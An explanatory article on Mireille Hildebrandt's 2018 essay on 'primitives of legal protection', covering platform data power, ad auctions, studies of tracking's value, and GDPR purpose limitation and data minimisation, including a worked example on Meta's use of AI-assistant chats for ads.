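# Mireille Hildebrandt's "Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms"

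## The essay and the ideas it starts from

*Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms* is a 2018 essay in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* by Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher whose work combines law and computer science. The essay is about the power of data-driven platforms, which are companies that connect groups of users and steer their dealings by analysing data about their behaviour. Hildebrandt argues that people can contest this power only if a few basic legal rights work in practice.

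Hildebrandt held two posts at the time, a research chair in the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a part-time chair in the science faculty of Radboud University Nijmegen. The essay came out of a Georgetown symposium on the governance of information platforms on 23 February 2018, to which the law professors Julie Cohen and Paul Ohm had invited her. Three months later, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR and the 1995 directive it replaced both include versions of all the rights Hildebrandt proposes. The rights themselves were therefore familiar to European lawyers, but the United States had no comparable federal statute.

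Cohen's introduction to the same journal issue, *Information Platforms and the Law* (2018), rejected the common picture of technology as an irresistible force and law as an immovable object. Cohen argued that information technologies are highly configurable and that well-resourced parties shape them. Legal institutions, in Cohen's account, are also human artefacts with no fixed form. Hildebrandt's proposal depends on both points being true. Rights could not change platforms if there were only one way to build them.

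### The argument in steps

The abstract of the essay sets out a chain of reasoning that runs roughly as follows.

1. Platforms concentrate both selling power (monopoly) and buying power (monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer).
2. This concentration rests on a "pseudo-omniscient" data architecture, and extends it. The architecture feeds on data that flow with fewer and fewer breaks between one setting and another.
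3. As the architecture spreads into smart homes, driverless cars and smart cities, it may at some point shrink or wipe out "semantic discontinuity", the gaps between contexts and meanings that leave room for dissent.
4. Those gaps depend on a text-driven environment, a society whose institutions and law work through written language. Nobody can take them for granted in an environment that runs on data.
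5. Competition law, consumer law and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) cannot by themselves make algorithmic decisions open to challenge.
6. They need working rights to data minimisation (process only the personal data that the stated purpose requires) and purpose limitation (do not use data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection). They also need a right not to be subject to automated decisions without a contestable justification, that is, reasons that the person affected can attack as legally or factually wrong.
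7. Once these rights operate, they break the seamless flow of data and reopen room for innovation and for individual and political self-determination.

The links differ in strength. The third is a forecast, which Hildebrandt hedges with "may at some point". The seventh, that the architecture "will be ruptured", is a forecast without a hedge. The fifth and sixth are claims about how bodies of law depend on one another, and they can stand without the third. Someone refused a loan by a scoring system needs reasons they can dispute, whether or not smart cities ever close the space for dissent. The words "by themselves" in the fifth link show that Hildebrandt thinks competition law and consumer law lack a foundation, but doesn't dismiss them.

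In computing, a "primitive" is a basic element that a language or system supplies ready-made and that programmers use to build everything else. Whole numbers and addition are primitives in most programming languages. Cryptography offers a closer parallel. A secure connection to a bank's website combines several primitives, such as a digital signature and a hash function (a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint). If one of them fails, careful design of the parts built on it may not keep the connection secure.

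Hildebrandt's abstract does not define the word, but this sense fits her use of it. A primitive of legal protection would be a basic right that other legal protections need in order to work against data-driven systems. She calls for "a small set" of them and names the rights in the sixth step. Her adjectives show that she mainly wants familiar rights to work better, rather than a new list of rights. The rights to minimisation and purpose limitation must be "effective and practical", a phrase close to the European Court of Human Rights' standing formula that rights must be practical and effective, not theoretical or illusory. The right concerning automated decisions must be "actionable", so that a person can bring a claim on it.

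The analogy is limited because engineers can specify a hash function exactly and test whether it behaves as specified, whereas a right such as purpose limitation depends on words like "incompatible", whose meaning lawyers dispute. In Hildebrandt's own theory of law, this openness is a strength.

### Personal data, profiles and models

Her rights attach to particular things and parties, so the reader needs some terms from the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. An identification number, location data or an online identifier may be enough to identify someone, so much of what a platform records about people's clicks and movements counts as personal data. The controller decides why and how to process the data and has most of the duties. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate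 a person, for instance to predict their health, reliability, economic situation or behaviour. Here, a profile is the resulting set of inferences. The regulation also covers controllers outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it applies to most of the large American platforms.

Data minimisation and purpose limitation apply only to information that meets the definition of personal data. That definition is now under political debate, because the EU is negotiating a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they chose to keep the existing definition and to add standards on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other direct identifiers with codes.

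Platforms produce profiles largely through machine learning. Hildebrandt's *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016) uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of machine learning: a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E.

A lender, for example, might want to predict who will repay. E is a file of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". T is sorting borrowers into those two groups, and P might be the share that the program sorts correctly. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then check the model on loans it was not trained on. Once the model is in use, the lender enters the facts about a new applicant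 and receives a score.

People make choices at every stage of this process. *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt's later working paper on computational law, lists several: which cases enter the data, who labels them and how, which family of mathematical functions the developers search, which measure of performance they use, and how they penalise errors. A lender that counts a late payment as a default has interpreted the word "default", though no applicant will see that interpretation. The new applicant's score also comes from other people's histories, and nobody has assessed this applicant individually. Hildebrandt thinks that people subject to such decisions must for that reason be able to contest how the system has classified them.

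Machine learning is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, which requires a controller to name a purpose before collecting data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, describes the discovery of patterns that people did not anticipate as the very purpose of machine learning, and a controller cannot name those patterns in advance.

### Why text matters to law

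The fourth step of the argument, about the text-driven environment, is the least familiar, and Hildebrandt had worked it out in earlier writings. It relies on the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, which is what an environment makes possible, or rules out, for a particular creature. For example, most adults can climb a flight of stairs, but a baby or someone in a wheelchair cannot. The affordance therefore depends on both the stairs and the person, and it changes when either does. In *Saved by Design?*, a short note published six months before the symposium, Hildebrandt (2017) adopts this relational view and applies it to technologies, including those that operate out of the user's sight.

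Writing is one of those technologies. A speaker can correct a listener who misunderstands, but a writer is usually absent, so readers have to work out what the text means, and they reach different conclusions. Print multiplied texts and readers, which increased the need for interpretation and argument. In Hildebrandt's account, a legislature that publishes a statute therefore loses control over how people read it. When readers disagree, an independent court decides, and it can decide against the government that issued the rule. She describes this as a shift from rule by law, in which rulers enforce their own reading of their own commands, to the rule of law.

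The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park illustrates the mechanism. It is unclear whether "vehicle" includes a bicycle or an ambulance, so someone who is fined can argue that the ban does not apply. A judge who rules on the point settles it for later cases too, which makes the law more predictable. Hildebrandt considers ambiguity a "feature" and not a "bug", and she sees this combination of contestability and predictability as the heart of the rule of law.

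If the park instead installs a gate controlled by a sensor and a trained model, the cyclist who finds it closed has no sentence to reread or word to argue over, although the training labels contain somebody's interpretation of "vehicle". In the 2016 article, Hildebrandt argues more generally that law works with meaning and action, whereas data-driven systems are built from information and behaviour. Her example is A/B testing, in which a company sends half of its visitors to one version of a web page and half to another, records their clicks, keeps the version with the better response and starts again. The process can run continuously without human attention. Visitors see only the version they are sent to, and are never given a claim they could dispute.

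An obvious worry is technological determinism, the idea that machines determine what societies become. Hildebrandt answers that to afford something is to make it possible, not to cause it. The answer is fair, but it weakens her thesis about both text and data-driven systems. Printing presses also served absolute monarchs, and a statute does little for a person who cannot pay a lawyer. Text made contestation possible, but courts, procedures and professions were also needed. Hildebrandt acknowledges this when she writes that legal protection could not be taken for granted in the era of text either. By the same reasoning, data-driven systems do not rule out contestation, but they don't provide it unless somebody builds it in. The essay's argument requires only this weaker claim.

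Since 2018, the line between language and computation has also blurred, because language models now write fluent reasons on request. The distinction still holds. Hildebrandt maintains that a legal argument is valid because the norms it invokes are valid and apply to the case, and statistical resemblance to earlier arguments cannot replace that. Generated reasons do give the person affected something to challenge, but they may have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

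### Building in the ability to object

If contestation has to be built in, the law must shape the design of systems. In *Affording Fundamental Rights*, Cohen (2017) drew a similar lesson from Hildebrandt's earlier work, concluding that talk of fundamental rights must extend to affordances to remain effective. Hildebrandt calls this project "legal protection by design", which *Legal Protection by Design* defines as writing the protection provided by fundamental rights and the rule of law's checks and balances into the information and communication infrastructure.

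Legal protection by design differs from automated compliance, which some lawyers call "legal by design". Under automated compliance, a leased car's software might disable the engine when a payment fails to arrive. The software enforces the contract, and the driver cannot breach it even with a good reason, such as a bank error. Hildebrandt regards "legal by design" as a contradiction in terms, because legal norms need interpretation before anyone can apply them, and a rule that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration, not law. Under legal protection by design, the carmaker might have to provide software that warns the driver, states the ground for the shutdown, accepts an objection and keeps the engine running until a person with the authority to decide has reviewed the objection.

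Hildebrandt's own design suggestions include systems that outsiders can test, default settings that introduce procedural checks, logs, and an "objection" or "appeal" button that leads to a competent human being. In the 2017 note she adds that developers should offer more than one way of modelling the same situation, so that there are competing predictions. She wants legal duties rather than codes of ethics, so that these protections don't depend on the goodwill of the companies involved. Article 25 of the GDPR already imposes one such duty, data protection by design and by default. She also warns that design is necessary but not sufficient.

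The distinction is clear for the leased car but harder to maintain for the primitives themselves. In her January 2020 slides, *legal protection by design*, Hildebrandt listed data minimisation and purpose limitation among the design principles for machine learning, under the label "work in progress". Yet a database that refuses every query outside a declared purpose enforces a legal norm automatically, much as the car does. The two could differ on her requirement that people must always be able to resist and contest the norms a design imposes. The database meets that requirement only if someone outside the company can find out which purpose it enforces and can argue before a regulator or a court that the purpose is too broad.

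## How platforms turn behavioural data into power

Hildebrandt begins with the economic claim that platforms hold both selling and buying power, and that this power rests on data. Advertising is the clearest case because it pays for most search engines and social networks, and because researchers can use ad prices to measure what the data are worth.

### From a click to an auction

Sellers of advertising measured audiences long before the internet. Cohen (2017), in *Law for the Platform Economy*, describes the meter Arthur Nielsen's company used to record when American households had their radios on and which station they chose. Advertisers who bought the ratings learned about a mass audience rather than particular listeners. That changed in the mid-1990s, when researchers at the browser company Netscape devised the cookie, a small piece of code that a website places in a visitor's browser.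 Cookies made online shopping baskets possible and let a site recognise returning visitors. Other companies could place cookies through the same page, so an advertising firm present on thousands of sites could follow one browser across all of them. Smartphones later added a nearly continuous stream of data.

The business model is a feedback loop. A platform collects records of behaviour from its own services and from other companies' sites and apps. It uses them to infer a profile of each user, which might include a prediction that the user is about to move house. When the user opens a page, the platform auctions the page's advertising space before the page finishes loading. It then records whether the user clicks or buys, and adjusts its predictions for the next auction accordingly.

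In auctions where advertisers pay per click, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate to get the expected value of showing the ad once, so the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. In this illustration, with invented numbers, a shoe shop and a removal firm compete for one space.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate, no behavioural data | Expected value | Predicted click rate, with behavioural data | Expected value |
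|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | €2.00 | 1% | €0.020 | 1% | €0.020 |
| Removal firm | €1.20 | 1% | €0.012 | 2.5% | €0.030 |

The shoe shop wins without behavioural data, but once the platform has detected signs of a house move, the removal firm wins with a bid 40% lower.

Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. Without behavioural data, the shoe shop would pay €1.20, so the platform could expect 1.2 cents per showing. With the data, the removal firm wins and pays €0.80, because 2.5% of €0.80 equals the shoe shop's 2 cents. The platform can then expect 2 cents per showing, two-thirds more than before, although the winner pays less per click.

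The platform then updates its estimate from the result. If the 2.5% came from one click in 40 showings to similar users, another 60 showings without a click would cut the estimate to 1%, and the shoe shop would win again. Real systems use far more variables, but they also update their estimates from recorded responses.

Advertisers choose their bids, but the platform alone supplies the predicted click rate. Cohen points out that advertisers cannot easily check the quality of the placements they buy because platforms keep their operations secret. A rival platform with fewer records also tends to predict clicks less accurately, earn less from each ad space and have less to spend on attracting users.

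### Who sells and who buys

The abstract of Hildebrandt's essay does not name the parties on each side of these markets, but her later article, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), distinguishes the businesses that want to reach people, the publishers that sell advertising space, the intermediaries that negotiate between them, and the consumers. A large platform can be both publisher and intermediary.

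As a seller, the platform charges advertisers for access to its users, and it can charge more if advertisers have nowhere else to go. As a buyer, it gets attention and data from users in return for a service such as a search engine or a social network, and ad space from outside publishers such as newspapers in return for part of what advertisers spend. A dominant platform can pay publishers less. It can also track users more or show them more ads for the same service. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Looking Up in the Data-Driven Economy* (2017) likewise treats "e-monopsony" as a problem of an economy dominated by a few super-platforms.

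One firm can hold both positions because it deals with each group separately. Cohen explains that it can charge one group nothing and profit from another. Users join because other users are already there. Smaller platforms then sign agreements with the dominant platform to reach those users, and give it more information about what the users do online.

"Monopoly" is a strong word for this. Google and Facebook together took about 65% of digital advertising revenue around 2017, according to figures Cohen cites, which is a high share but split between two companies. In 2022 Hildebrandt wrote of "quasi-monopolies". On the buying side, EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that *Guardian* staff tested the system in 2016 by buying advertising space in their own paper, and in the worst cases only 30% of the money reached it. Intermediaries evidently kept a great deal, but several may stand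 between an advertiser and a newspaper, so the test does not show that any one of them was a dominant buyer.

### The gaps between contexts

Hildebrandt calls the architecture of these platforms "pseudo-omniscient" because a platform that holds someone's searches, purchases and movements may seem to know everything about them but has only data and inferences. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) describes turning life into data as a translation that loses something, and argues that the same person can always be computed in several ways.

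One of Hildebrandt's examples is an algorithm trained on the records of pneumonia patients. It was highly accurate on its data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, when doctors know them to be signs of high risk. Patients with these conditions may have fared better than others because hospitals routinely admitted them.

Her other term, the "seamless" data ecosystem, describes one in which data pass from one setting to another without barriers. Suppose a smart home records its owner walking about at three in the morning. The family knows the baby was crying, but a car insurer that obtained the record might read it as a sign of tired driving, and an employer as a sign of unreliability. Neither can interpret the record if it stays in the house.

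Hildebrandt is concerned with homes, cars and cities because people cannot leave them as easily as they can close a web page. In the 2019 article she adopts the idea of "capture" from Philip Agre, a scholar of computing and privacy. Designers reorganise a human activity so that it produces data a machine can read, because computers cannot simply watch the activity. A "like" button, for example, turns approval into a click that a computer can record. If builders and carmakers do the same to heating, driving and walking down a street, people will have fewer places where they can act without a system classifying what they do.

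Julie Cohen coined the term "semantic discontinuity" for the opposite condition in *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012). She argues that people form a self partly by managing boundaries, such as by showing different sides of themselves to colleagues and friends. They can do this only if the rules and systems that handle information about them are complex and incomplete enough to keep these parts of their lives separate. Cohen wanted lawmakers to develop ways to assess semantic discontinuity and to maintain a minimum level of it.

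Hildebrandt extends Cohen's concept. Cohen mainly used it to defend the room people need to develop as individuals and to innovate. Hildebrandt also uses it to defend room for dissent and legal challenge, and proposes her primitives as a way to "shoot holes" in the continuity that platforms create.

This picture has two problems. First, Cohen's own analysis of platforms emphasises barriers as much as flows, since platforms add friction to networks so that users cannot easily switch to a rival. Data therefore move into a platform more easily than out of it, and several companies each hold a large but partial picture of the same person. Some discontinuity remains between these companies, but only because it suits their business, not because users control it. Second, gaps are sometimes harmful. A patient with a drug allergy wants the record to follow them into every hospital, so a right that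 protects gaps has to distinguish harmful flows from useful ones.

### What tracking is worth

If behavioural data give platforms so much power, the data should have market value, but how much they are worth to publishers is disputed.

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, studied how users' cookies affect what publishers earn. The trade publication MediaPost reported that they examined millions of ads shown on one large media company's sites during one week in May 2016. Cookies raised the company's revenue by only 4%, or $0.00008 per ad. Those figures imply revenue of about $2 per thousand ads without cookies and $2.08 with them.

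Three months later Google, which had a commercial stake in the answer, published a very different result. When it disabled cookies for a random portion of traffic to large publishers' sites, news publishers earned 62% less from that traffic, according to MediaPost. Google also cited earlier academic estimates that publishers earn 52% less from users who opt out of behavioural advertising, and between 37.5% and 66% less from users without cookies.

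Part of the disagreement arises because people who block or delete cookies differ from people who don't, for example in the devices they use, and advertisers might pay less to reach them even if they could be tracked. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023) analysed 42 million ad showings at 111 publishers and found prices about 60% lower where tracking was unavailable. The gap shrank to 18% after they controlled for differences between users, advertisers and publishers. An early summary by Laub and colleagues in 2020 had put it at about 30%.

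Random assignment, as in Google's experiment, removes the differences between users. But when only some users lose their cookies, advertisers can move their money to the users they can still track, and the experiment would then overstate what publishers would lose if tracking ended for everyone. Since 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and sites. Economists can use this large case to look for the shift in spending and to see whether revenue recovers over time. Most published estimates measure only the immediate effect.

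More precise data can lower prices. Laub and colleagues point out that narrow targeting can leave few advertisers competing for a user. In the invented auction, if the data also showed that this user never buys shoes online, the shoe shop's predicted rate would fall to 0.2% and its expected value to 0.4 cents. The removal firm would then need to pay only €0.16 per click. The platform could expect 0.4 cents per showing, a third of what it would have earned with no behavioural data.

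An adjusted loss of 18% seems a more reasonable guide than either 4% or 62%, though it comes from European desktop browsing in 2016. Hildebrandt's account does not depend on this figure. If publishers gain little from tracking while intermediaries prosper, that fits her claim about buying power, but even if they gain a lot, they depend on data they cannot collect themselves. The studies measure only what advertisers pay, so they cannot show whether the ads change anyone's mind.

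### When the predictions are wrong

Hildebrandt argues that a platform can manipulate people even when it draws wrong inferences about them, because acting on those inferences reshapes their surroundings. Suppose a platform wrongly infers that a nurse has no interest in management and stops showing her advertisements for senior posts. She loses opportunities because of the error, and she cannot object because she doesn't know what she has missed.

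The reply works well for exclusion but less well for manipulation in the ordinary sense, which involves steering someone towards a chosen result. A platform that guesses badly may harm people at random, but it cannot reliably make them buy or vote as a client wishes. The auction provides a better answer. A predicted click rate of 2.5% means that 39 of 40 people will not click, and the platform still profits if the rate is right for the group. A platform can therefore predict individuals poorly and still gain market power through commercial success.

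By 2022 Hildebrandt had moved closer to the sceptics. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* is about recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, posts, products or ads to show each user. These systems cannot observe what people like, need or want, so their developers have to pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for these, such as clicks or past purchases. The developers also have to choose with two goals in mind, pleasing the user and earning money for the platform. Hildebrandt argues that the system will therefore partly create the preferences it is supposed to detect.

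She also draws on the Goodhart effect from economics, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a video service treats watching to the end as a sign of enjoyment and recommends accordingly, viewers see more of whatever kept them watching before, and the record of their choices increasingly reflects what the service offered. People also sense how a system classifies them and change their behaviour, so past data become a poor guide to future data. Hildebrandt concludes that predicting and creating preferences on a massive scale "will not work in the long run". This seems too confident, because platforms constantly retrain their models, as in the loop described above, and a proxy that is always slightly out of date can still make money.

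Hildebrandt cites two companies as evidence that targeted advertising disappoints. The *New York Times* stopped behavioural advertising in Europe when the GDPR took effect and reported higher advertising revenue. Procter & Gamble cut its digital advertising budget and reported reaching 10% more people. Neither case has a control group. A famous newspaper can also sell space directly to advertisers in ways a small website cannot, and Procter & Gamble's figure measures reach rather than sales.

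Better evidence is hard to obtain, partly because platforms control access to it. Hildebrandt describes how Facebook threatened researchers at New York University with legal action in 2020 for collecting data on how political ads were targeted, some of it from volunteers. The researchers had found that many ads were missing from the library where Facebook was supposed to disclose them. The following year AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, abandoned a study of Instagram's newsfeed after a similar threat. These episodes support her account of platform power more directly than the price studies do, because they concern a company's ability to stop outsiders from checking its claims.

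### Consent or pay

Under the GDPR, users' consent to all this counts only if they give it freely. Hildebrandt can imagine people freely consenting to data use that produces relevant recommendations. She doubts that they would agree to recommendations that mainly serve an advertiser or a platform unless the platform put undue pressure on them, for example by making a free service depend on their agreement.

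"Consent or pay" models, in which users either accept tracking for advertising or buy a subscription, test that view. Meta introduced this choice on Facebook and Instagram in the EU in November 2023, charging €9.99 a month on the web. Meta relied on a July 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice said that users who refuse such processing must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court also said that a company's dominance matters in deciding whether consent was free, which makes Hildebrandt's point about market power relevant to the law of consent.

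In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that large platforms usually cannot obtain valid consent by offering users only a choice between paying and being tracked. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to offer one from January 2026, free of charge and with less personalised ads. EU law has not prohibited subscriptions as an alternative to tracking, but the regulators' position is that the largest platforms must also offer a free version that uses less personal data.

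## Limiting what data may be used for

Even the free, less personalised version of Facebook that Meta agreed to offer needs some personal data. When a company has obtained data lawfully, the GDPR still restricts what it may use the data for (purpose limitation) and how much it may process (data minimisation). Both restrictions serve Hildebrandt's aim of interrupting the flow of data between settings.

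### Naming a purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The rule is aimed at function creep, the gradual spread of data or a system to uses beyond its original purpose. A city might install cameras to bill drivers for a toll, then let the police search the pictures for suspects, and later let the tax office check who drives a company car at weekends. Each new use looks small, but nobody told the drivers about either one when the cameras were installed.

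The duty to name a purpose is weaker than it sounds. European regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, and in 2014 the Dutch authority rejected Google's "the provision of the Google service" for the same reason. But in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Biega and the law professor Finck point out that a video service could instead write "provide personalized video recommendations" and would very likely comply, without changing anything it does. They regard this half of the rule as largely a matter of skilled drafting. A controller can even list purposes it does not yet pursue, in case it wants to pursue them later.

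The compatibility requirement is harder to avoid through careful wording. In one of Biega and Finck's examples, a company that collected an address for billing cannot use it to recommend things near the customer's home. A new purpose can still be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors the controller must weigh: any link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation. The controller can skip the test if the person consents to the new use or if certain kinds of legislation permit it. The GDPR also treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes, subject to safeguards.

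### From a conversation to an advertisement

Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI assistant, which had more than a billion monthly users, to choose the posts and ads they see. According to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Applying the GDPR test to it is therefore a thought experiment. Suppose Meta had included the EU, and a woman in Lyon had asked the assistant in November how to keep paying her rent after losing her job. Suppose too that Meta had told her only that it would use her messages to answer her questions.

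**Link between the purposes.** An ad serves whoever pays for it, not the user who asked a question, even if Meta could say that her answers and ads both become more relevant. Biega and Finck suggest a measurable link: two uses might be compatible if the same data improves performance at both, as when ratings that a shop collected to recommend hiking gear also improve its recommendations of hiking clothes. Such a link cannot be sufficient, because almost any profitable reuse would have it. For example, Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations* illustrates Meta's change with a chat about hiking that leads to ads for boots, and such a chat probably does predict clicks on those ads.

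Someone who asks for advice in a one-to-one conversation would not normally expect an advertiser to benefit from it. Regulators give weight to such expectations, but Biega and Finck note that expectations change with practice, so a use that shocks people today may be what they expect in ten years. The people affected may not have been in the conversation. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy also covers what others tell the assistant about a user.

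**Nature of the data.** Meta excluded conversations about political and religious views, sexual orientation, health and trade union membership, according to MLex's *Meta to personalize ads, content based on user interactions with Meta AI* (2025). The GDPR gives special protection to data on these topics. Unemployment and rent arrears are not on the list, though most people would consider them private. Meta's software also has to recognise the excluded topics, which can be hard because a question about fasting, for example, could concern religion, health or neither.

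An unwanted ad for boots does little harm, but an ad for a high-interest loan could do a great deal of harm to someone who cannot pay her rent.

**Safeguards.** Meta began notifying users on 7 October, more than two months before the change. Accounts differ on whether users could refuse. Digital Watch reports that they could opt out in their settings, but Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reports that they could avoid it only by not using the assistant. Meta's announcement describes the settings as a way to adjust the content and ads people see, which fits Reuters' account better. Pseudonymisation would not help much, because the ad has to reach the same person who asked the question.

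On these facts the reuse looks incompatible, and Meta would need the woman's consent. But this protects only the conversations she had before the change. Once Meta names advertising as a purpose in advance, it collects each new message partly for advertising, so there is no reuse to test for compatibility. Meta would still need a legal basis, and the Digital Markets Act separately requires the largest platforms to obtain consent before they combine personal data across their services.

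Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, object that controllers themselves judge whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, by criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". A regulator or court can overrule a controller, but only if it learns of the reuse.

### How much data is necessary

Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Biega and Finck remark that a shop that asks for customers' full date of birth in order to recommend products is usually collecting irrelevant data. But adequacy may require the controller to have more data about a group if a model makes more mistakes about that group because few of its members appear in the training data.

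What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, so a broad purpose could make minimisation meaningless. If the purpose is to show people the ads they are most likely to click, any record that improves the prediction might count as necessary. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21) on 4 October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about being shown ads aimed at gay people, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. The court held that minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained, on and off the platform, for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data.

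Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation obtained from outside apps and websites. The court set no maximum storage period and left the Austrian courts to apply the ruling. Still, the ruling goes further than the compatibility test in the Lyon example, because it limits the use of data for advertising even where advertising was the declared purpose from the start.

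Whether companies could work with less data is partly an empirical matter. Biega and Finck's article is a review, not an experiment, and the studies it collects mostly find diminishing returns. One of them, by Hestness and colleagues (2017), trained deep-learning models on training sets of different sizes for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples *n*:

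error ≈ *a* × *n*^(−*b*), with *b* between about 0.07 and 0.35.

Halving the data therefore multiplies the error by 2^*b*, an increase of between 5% and 27%. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data when *b* is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. Extra data keep reducing the error, but by less and less, so the formula has no point beyond which a lawyer could call more data unnecessary. The formula is also based on the number of examples in a training set, whereas a user may care more about how much the company knows about them in particular.

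Recommender systems come closer to that concern. Biega and colleagues simulated them in 2020 with only part of each user's history, and found that average accuracy might fall little but that some users lost much more accuracy than others. The legal standard could therefore affect which records a company deletes, depending on whether it may keep any data that improve the service on average or only data that improve it for the person they describe. Biega's earlier simulations had also shown that a system can shuffle search queries or ratings between users' profiles and still personalise fairly well. The company then holds as much data as before, but each profile is a less accurate record of one person.

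Less data does not always mean more privacy. Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal rule of data minimisation into an optimisation problem: remove as much data as possible while keeping the model's performance above a chosen level. They found a mismatch between the privacy people expect from minimisation and the privacy it delivers. This is partly because personal details are correlated, so someone can sometimes guess a deleted detail from the ones that remain.

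### The case for free reuse

Several lawyers thought these limits were a mistake. In *Regime Change?* (2016), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued that big data reaches its potential only if companies and researchers gather data on an unprecedented scale and reuse them "for different purposes over and over again". In the same year, Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". They proposed that controllers should instead have to justify each use by a legitimate interest, weighed against the interests of the people concerned.

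This is a serious argument, because the value of a dataset is often unknown when somebody creates it. Biega and Finck give the example of recordings from voice-operated devices, which researchers might use to train algorithms that predict a speaker's health. It is also hard to see why the originally stated purpose should prevent a new use that helps people and harms nobody.

The GDPR already allows part of this through its exception for statistics. Under it, a company may use customer data to estimate how many customers will leave next year. According to Biega and Finck, the company could not use the exception to predict whether one particular customer will leave and then offer that customer a better deal, because the results must not support decisions about individuals. Most of what platforms do with data does support such decisions, so the exception does not cover it. The controller would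 also do the weighing of interests, without a purpose stated in advance to compare the new use against. With a stated purpose, the woman in Lyon can at least compare Meta's new use of her messages with what it told her in November.

### Hildebrandt's argument from method

Hildebrandt replies that the critics misunderstand machine learning. Anyone who trains a model must already specify the task T, performance measure P and experience E of Mitchell's definition, and cannot do this sensibly without knowing what the model is for. "Without defining a purpose for them, machines cannot learn," Hildebrandt writes in the 2019 article. If so, stating a purpose in advance would be good method as well as a legal duty, and the supposed conflict between data protection and innovation would largely disappear.

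She supports this with what the medical informatician Johan van der Lei called the first law of informatics in 1991, that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, and not at all if no purpose was defined. Van der Lei was concerned with valid conclusions, not privacy. For example, hospital staff who choose diagnostic codes for billing may record what an insurer will pay for rather than what the patient had, and a model trained to predict illness from those codes would partly learn billing practice. Hildebrandt adds that larger datasets contain more accidental patterns, and that an algorithm tuned for one task is not guaranteed to work on another. She concludes that data collected for another purpose, or for none, are not fit for a proper research design.

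Hildebrandt makes at least part of this case in the essay. Biega and Finck quote its warning that excess data create risks ranging from "hacking to unreliable inferences resulting in incorrect, wrongful, and potentially dangerous decisions". So she was already citing the reliability of inferences as a reason for minimisation in 2018. She gives the fuller argument, with van der Lei's law, in the 2019 article, which she had presented in Tel Aviv about six weeks before the Georgetown symposium.

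The argument has limits, because a model can be statistically sound even when it reuses data for an incompatible purpose. In the example of Meta's conversations, T is to predict whether a user will click on an ad, P is the accuracy of the predictions, and E is a year of conversations matched with records of clicks. A statistician could find nothing wrong with this. Even if the company tested the model on fresh data and published every failure, the reuse would be just as incompatible as before. Conversely, a hospital may use patients' records for exactly the care they expected and still build a bad model, as the example of pneumonia and asthma showed.

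The law and sound method also differ in timing, because the law requires a purpose before data are collected, while sound method requires a task before a model is trained, which may be years later. Van der Lei's law does not close this gap, because data are sometimes reliable outside their original setting. Large language models, for example, perform well at tasks that nobody had in mind when writing the text they learn from. Reused data still need extra checks.

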